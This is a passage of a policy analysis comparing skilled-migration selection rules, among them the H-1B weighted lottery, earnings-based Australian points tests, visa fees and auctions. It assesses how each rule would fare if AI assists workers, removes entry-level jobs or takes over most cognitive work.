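|---|---|---|
| Level I starts at | $52,000 | $115,000 |
| Level II starts at | $64,000 | $140,000 |
| Level III starts at | $76,000 | $165,000 |
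| Level IV starts at | $88,000 | $190,000 |
| Salary offered | $90,000 | $130,000 |
| Entries | 4 | 1 |
| Estimated chance | 61% | 15% |

The engineer would earn $40,000 more but have a quarter of the accountant's chance of selection. IFP's *H1B Selection Comment* says the rule's central flaw is that it confuses seniority with skill. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG) adds that the wage levels are only weakly correlated with actual salaries. The levels also do not reflect exposure to AI, so the lottery can favour an accountant whose work AI may soon do.

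The rule makes it harder to hire beginners. For a foreign STEM graduate with three attempts, the chance of being selected at least once falls from 66% at the old average selection rate to 39% at Level I. DHS expected Level I workers to lose $858 million in wages to better-paid H-1B workers in the first year, and about $4.3 billion a year from 2030 as the effects on successive groups add up.

An employer can improve the odds by paying more. Raising the engineer's salary by $10,000 would reach Level II and double the entries, which is the kind of response DHS wants. To prevent manipulation, a job at several sites counts at the lowest level that applies to any of them, and a salary range counts at its lower end. USCIS can also revoke a petition if the employer later changes the job in an attempt to improve the odds unfairly.

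A stricter version would rank workers instead of weighting a lottery. DHS's *Modification of Registration Requirement for Petitioners Seeking To File Cap-Subject H-1B Petitions* (2021) would have filled places from the highest wage level down, leaving entry-level workers only the remaining places, but a court struck it down before it was used in any lottery. EIG's He and Ozimek propose ranking people by pay adjusted for age and local living costs, so a well-paid 24-year-old could rank above a 45-year-old with a higher salary.

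The Labor Department has also proposed a different wage floor, called experience benchmarking. According to IFP's *Prevailing Wage Experience Benchmarking*, employers would have to pay a migrant at least what the typical American with the same occupation, area, education and experience earns. This would prevent firms from hiring experienced migrants at beginners' pay, but would not require them to pay beginners as much as senior staff.

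### Points based on predicted earnings

Points tests usually reward traits that officials consider useful. Varela and Breunig (2026), in *Designing points-tested visas for Australia using Mincer regression models*, instead derived the points from what earlier migrants earned. They combined visa records and tax returns for 2010–11 to 2021–22 with census data, and estimated an earnings equation:

log of income = constant + English + education + age + sex + year + unexplained part

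Each coefficient gives the approximate percentage difference in income associated with a trait when the other traits are equal. Migrants with a PhD earned about 33% more than those with only a high school education, so a PhD is worth 33 points, which Varela and Breunig round to 35.

The points do not always follow the earnings equation. Men earned about 21% more than women, but awarding points for being male would be discriminatory. Master's degrees predicted a smaller gain than bachelor's degrees, possibly because people had chosen courses to improve their chances of a visa, so both are worth 15 points.

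The points for age are based on an Australian Treasury model of the taxes people pay and the public services they use over their lives. A new migrant aged 50 would have to earn about A$200,000 to benefit the budget as much as a 30-year-old earning A$100,000. Applicants under 30 therefore get 55 points and those over 40 get none, a much wider gap than in the current test.

Varela and Breunig offer three versions of a points test. The simplest uses age, English, education and Australian work experience. Another also gives up to 40 points for occupations in which earlier migrants earned more. Their preferred version has two routes. The route for people already working in Australia uses only their age and their income over two years. The other, mainly for everyone else, uses personal traits.

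The Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, prefers a single points test. In 2024, its researchers Coates, Wiltshire and Bradshaw proposed awarding points for income in Australia as well as for education, English and other traits. They also found little relationship between whether an occupation was on Australia's skilled list and its average pay. Varela and Breunig, by contrast, think separate routes would be easier to calibrate and require less paperwork.

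Two invented applicants show how the scoring works. The first is a 28-year-old software engineer with a master's degree, superior English and an income of A$110,000. The second is a 34-year-old nurse with a bachelor's degree, proficient English and an income of A$95,000. Both have worked in their occupations in Australia for more than a year.

| Points for | Engineer | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 55 | 45 |
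| English | 20 | 10 |
| Degree | 15 | 15 |
| Australian experience | 15 | 15 |
| Total without occupation | 105 | 85 |
| Occupation | 40 | 20 |
| Total with occupation | 145 | 105 |

The engineer gets 40 points for occupation because earlier migrants who listed that occupation earned 48% more than hospitality managers, the reference group. Nurses earned 12% more, which gives them 20 points. Varela and Breunig would give fewer points for education when they include occupation, but this would reduce the engineer's and the nurse's totals equally.

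The engineer also scores higher on the income route, with 55 points for age and 40 for income, against the nurse's 46 and 20. Under a combined test like Grattan's, using Varela and Breunig's illustrative points, the engineer scores 110 + 20 + 15 + 40 = 185 and the nurse 90 + 10 + 15 + 20 = 135.

The ranking could be wrong if AI changes what these occupations pay. Suppose engineers' advantage falls from 48% to 5% and nurses' rises from 12% to 35%. The correct occupation points would then be 0 for the engineer and 40 for the nurse, so the nurse would rank higher, with 125 points to the engineer's 105. But an equation that pools twelve years of tax returns would respond slowly. After one year of lower pay, engineers' average advantage would still be (11 × 48% + 5%) ÷ 12 ≈ 44%. It would stay above the 30% needed for 40 points until the sixth year, and by then many engineers would have received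 permanent residence.

Varela and Breunig acknowledge that the points they assign reflect historical relationships, though they mainly worry that applicants will adapt to a new test. Age, English and education explain little of the variation in migrants' income, even without AI. The basic equation accounts for only 20% of it, and adding occupation raises this to 33%.

Observed income responds faster. If the engineer took a job paying A$70,000, their income points would fall from 40 to zero within two years. But a high income now doesn't guarantee high earnings later. Varela and Breunig cite Swedish evidence that income at about 30 is a good guide to lifetime income, but that evidence comes from careers before AI could do much professional work.

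### What employers would pay for a visa

A government can also charge employers for visas, which raises revenue and gives places to firms willing to pay. The Trump administration's $100,000 fee, now suspended, applies to workers hired from abroad. Borjas (2026) makes the main economic case for such a fee in *The H-1B Wage Gap, Visa Fees, and Employer Demand*. The first version, published in February, estimated that H-1B workers earned 16% less on average than comparable Americans, and that a fee between $118,000 and $264,000 would raise the most revenue.

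Borjas revised the estimates in March. He compared the pay of 343,606 H-1B workers approved for fiscal 2021 to 2024 with that of US-born graduates in private firms, adjusting for age, sex, education, occupation, industry and metropolitan area. The pay gap was 15.5% before a small adjustment for time in the job, but it varied widely between firms. Tata Consultancy Services paid its H-1B workers about 19% less than comparable Americans, while Amazon's main services company paid about 19% more.

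In Borjas's model, an employer hires the migrant if:

migrant's pay + other costs or savings + fee ≤ comparable American's pay

If an American would earn $120,000 a year and an equally productive migrant $100,000, an employer who hires the migrant saves $20,000 a year, or $120,000 over the six years of an H-1B visa before discounting. The employer would therefore pay a fee of up to $120,000. Borjas estimated that 45% to 64% of past H-1B hires would still have been worthwhile for employers with a $100,000 fee. All 85,000 visas could still be filled, because many more employers wanted them than could get them. After allowing for pay rises and workers changing jobs, he estimated that a fee between $97,000 and $190,000 would raise the most revenue.

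This conclusion depends on strong demand. If AI cut the number of workers employers wanted to 170,000 and only 45% were worth the fee, employers would use 76,500 visas and leave 8,500 unused. The Cato Institute's *Trump's Other Tariff* reports that the actual fee had raised only $8.5 million, equivalent to 85 payments. That total doesn't test Borjas's model, in which employers pay for every new worker, because the actual fee exempted people already in the country.

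Other economists dispute the wage gap. An analysis by He and Ozimek reduced it to about 5% by comparing pay from the same year and locating Americans by workplace instead of home address. They also found that H-1B workers in their early twenties earned over 20% more than Americans of the same age, and that Americans began to earn more only at about 34. Clemens (2026), in *Immigrant-Native Wage Gaps and Immigration Tariffs*, found that H-1B workers earned about 6% more than Americans on average. Clemens attributes much of the difference between his result and Borjas's to how Borjas treated missing data, years, local labour markets and time in the job.

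Borjas, in *Revised Version of H-1B Wage Gap Paper Available*, replied that the wage gap remains after he matches the survey years, compares people in the same metropolitan area and limits the sample to private firms. Adjusting for Americans' longer job tenure reduced the gap by only about three percentage points. He and his critics still disagree about how to adjust pay for inflation and tenure, so the average gap is for now too uncertain to support a particular fee.

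Borjas expects a fee to make H-1B workers more skilled, because firms save about 32% on the wages of those in the most skilled quarter and nothing on those in the least skilled. But a fee favors the workers who save firms the most, and they may not be the highest paid. A migrant earning $90,000 in a job that pays Americans $110,000 saves the firm $120,000 over six years. One earning $200,000, the same as comparable Americans, saves it nothing, so the firm would pay the fee only if that migrant had some other advantage.

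He and Ozimek object that fees favour employers that underpay migrants. In *The H-1B Wage Gap Is Real*, Di Martino accepts that the gap exists but argues that a fee would shut out the highest-paid immigrants, who pay the most tax. Clemens argues that a fee designed to maximise revenue makes a country worse off than alternative policies would, even if migrants' own welfare is ignored.

An auction would let the price change with demand. If five employers bid $120,000, $80,000, $50,000, $30,000 and $10,000 for three visas, the three highest bidders could each pay $30,000, the highest losing bid. At a fixed fee of $100,000, only one employer would buy a visa. If AI halved every bid, the auction price would fall to $15,000 and all three visas would still sell, but none would sell at the fixed fee. Borjas thinks an auction might be more efficient but notes that it would require a new law.

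### Occupation lists, AI specialists and looser ties

As AI changes demand for workers, governments could revise occupation lists more often than every three years, the cycle planned in Britain. They might use monthly data on vacancies and pay, separated by seniority so that a shortage of experienced programmers would not open the visa to beginners. This suggestion is an inference from the weaknesses of existing shortage tests, and the Migration Advisory Committee has not proposed it.

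Varela and Breunig argue that permanent visas should not aim to fill shortages at all, because a migrant may stay for decades after a shortage that may last only a year or two. Many applicants also already work in Australia, so giving them permanent residence adds nobody to the workforce. Only about 30% to 40% of points-tested migrants worked in the occupation they had named, and about 20% worked at a lower skill level. People who named low-paid occupations were especially likely to work in a different one.

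More frequent revisions would not solve this, and could make planning harder for students who choose a degree years before they apply. Lists that change quickly therefore suit temporary sponsored visas better, where an employer has already offered a job.

A separate route for AI specialists would admit people for their expertise rather than to fill a general shortage of workers. The US O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability already works this way and has no annual cap, though it covers many fields. In October 2023, President Biden ordered agencies to make existing visas easier for AI experts to obtain, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

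Such a route needs a usable definition of an AI specialist, which job titles and occupation codes do not provide. A list of in-demand skills would soon be out of date. Officials could look at published research, widely used software, or assessments by other experts. These criteria favour people with established reputations and would miss some promising beginners. If AI took over much of AI research, this route could also select people whose work was no longer needed.

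Governments could also make it easier for migrants to leave their sponsors. According to Borjas, about 9.4% of H-1B workers changed employers in fiscal 2024, while 20% to 25% of similarly educated workers do so each year. Like Glennon, he suggests that this limited movement can hold down their pay. In related research, agreements that stop employees from joining competitors reduced wages by 4% to 14%. If H-1B workers could move freely, the wage gap and the amount employers would pay for a visa might both shrink.

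The EU Blue Card and Australia's sponsored visa already make migrants less dependent on one employer. Varela and Breunig suggest going further by guaranteeing permanent residence to temporary migrants who earn above a set amount. They think the government learns most of the useful information about a migrant in the first one or two years of a temporary visa. It would therefore learn little more by keeping someone dependent on a sponsor for ten years.

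### The rules under three conditions

None of these proposals includes an analysis of how it would work under different kinds of automation, so the following comparison of three cases is an inference from the rules themselves. In the first, AI mostly helps people do their jobs. In the second, it removes many entry-level jobs but leaves demand for experienced staff. In the third, it does most cognitive work more cheaply than people can.

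| Rule | AI mostly assists | AI removes entry-level jobs | AI does most cognitive work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted lottery | Mainly senior staff, whatever the occupation pays | Mainly senior staff | The few people employers still register |
| Points for predicted earnings | Young graduates in well-paid fields | Young graduates who may not find a first job | People with qualifications that used to pay well |
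| Points for observed income | Established high earners | People who already have experience | People in the few jobs that still pay well |
| Fixed fee | Workers who save or earn firms the most | Mainly experienced workers | Almost nobody |
| Auction | The same kinds of workers, with every place filled | Mainly experienced workers, at a lower price | Few workers, at a price near zero |
| Frequently revised list | People in occupations that seem short of staff | Experienced staff, if the list separates them | Mostly people in hands-on work |
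| AI specialist route | Leading researchers and engineers | The same group | Few people, if AI also does research |
| Looser ties | Whoever the main rule admits | Whoever the main rule admits | Whoever the main rule admits |

The risk of a wrong choice depends more on the type of visa than on which of the three conditions occurs.

| Rule | Who bears most of the risk | How fast a government can correct it |
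|---|---|---|
| Weighted lottery | Sponsored migrants, and beginners it turns away | By the next lottery, if it changes the regulation in time |
| Points for predicted earnings | Migrants without suitable work, and taxpayers | Years, and not for people already admitted |
| Points for observed income | Temporary migrants who have not yet qualified | About two years, before it grants residence |
| Fixed fee | Employers that pay for workers they stop needing | When it changes the fee |
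| Auction | Employers that bid too much | At the next auction |
| Frequently revised list | Migrants in delisted jobs, and employers left off the list | Months, if the data are good |
| AI specialist route | Migrants, or taxpayers if residence is permanent | When it changes the criteria |
| Looser ties | Shared between migrants and taxpayers | Migrants can change jobs without waiting for a new rule |

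Regulations can change quickly. DHS proposed the weighted lottery in September 2025, published the final rule in December and put it into effect in February 2026. Finding out that the weights were wrong would take much longer, because someone would first have to track what happened to the people selected.

#### If AI mostly assists workers

Pay remains a useful guide when AI makes workers more productive and they share in the gains. A test based on observed income then works well, and one based on predicted earnings works reasonably well as long as the ranking of occupations stays about the same. The weighted lottery is a poorer choice because it ignores differences in pay between occupations. A fee has a similar problem, since it favours workers whose pay is low relative to the value of their work.

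The strongest argument for admitting beginners is fiscal. Di Martino, cited by He and Ozimek, estimates that a 30-year-old immigrant with a bachelor's degree improves US public finances by $1.6 million over 30 years, compared with about $919,000 for a 40-year-old and a slightly negative amount for a 50-year-old. Turning away a good 25-year-old in favour of a better-paid 45-year-old could therefore cost the government a lot of money. But these estimates depend on forecasts of earnings over three decades, so they become much less reliable if AI replaces workers.

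#### If AI removes many entry-level jobs

The rules differ most in whom they admit in this case. The weighted lottery and income tests favour experienced people, whom employers still want, while a points test that rewards youth admits many of those least likely to find work. The 28-year-old engineer in the earlier example gets 55 points for age whether or not firms are hiring junior engineers. If the forecast is wrong, the engineer keeps permanent residence but may have to take lower-skilled work, and the government collects less tax than it expected.

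Excluding all beginners causes problems later, because today's juniors will be the senior staff of the 2030s. Countries could hire experienced people from abroad instead, but those people have to be trained somewhere first. If every country left that training to others, experienced workers would become scarce.

One answer would combine several published ideas. A government could admit some beginners with job offers, ranking them by how their pay compares with that of people the same age, as EIG suggests. They could then work for any employer for two years and gain permanent residence if they earned enough, as in Varela and Breunig's income route. Migrants would still bear the risk of failing, but for two years instead of ten, and could look for another job without a sponsor. The two years would have to start with a migrant's first job, or a slow job search could use up most of them.

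This design would not help much if there were almost no entry-level jobs. The government would then have to offer fewer places to beginners or pay employers to train them. Frequently revised lists could help it decide which to do.

#### If AI does most cognitive work more cheaply

Governments would learn little from wages and shortages about whom to admit for cognitive work. AI's low price would hold down pay, even for talented or well-educated workers. Some salaries might stay high only because the law requires a human to sign a document or because customers prefer a person, and governments using a points test could mistake those salaries for evidence of exceptional skill. Shortages would seldom appear, because a firm that could not find an accountant would use more AI.

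Past earnings would be even more misleading. A points test based on tax returns from before automation would keep favouring programmers after employers stopped wanting them. An auction would at least reflect the fall in demand, because the price would drop towards zero. But if migrants could pay employers to bid for them, the price would mostly reflect how much people wanted to live in the country, and the visas would go to those who could afford them.

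Countries could still admit migrants for work that people did better than machines. Care workers, nurses and electricians might qualify through job offers, as long as robots had not taken over their tasks too. A few researchers might also remain useful, though officials would need direct evidence of what each researcher added to AI's work.

Other grounds for admission do not depend on labour, so they require no forecast of what anyone will earn. Countries already admit people to join their families and to protect them from persecution. Some, such as the members of the EU, have agreed to let each other's citizens live in their countries. The United States also gives some green cards by lottery to people from countries that send few immigrants.

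Varela and Breunig suggest moving places to visas with non-economic aims if too many skilled migrants compete for high-paid jobs. They were writing about the effects of immigration, but the same response would make sense if AI caused the surplus. The number admitted would then depend on public support, housing and how willing residents were to share tax revenue and income from AI with newcomers.

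People admitted under the old rules would have a separate claim. A migrant eight years into a ten-year wait for settlement has worked, paid taxes and perhaps raised children in the country on the understanding that staying employed would let them settle. If AI then removes that job along with most similar ones, continued employment can no longer be used to judge whether the migrant has kept their side of the arrangement. The government could count years of residence instead.
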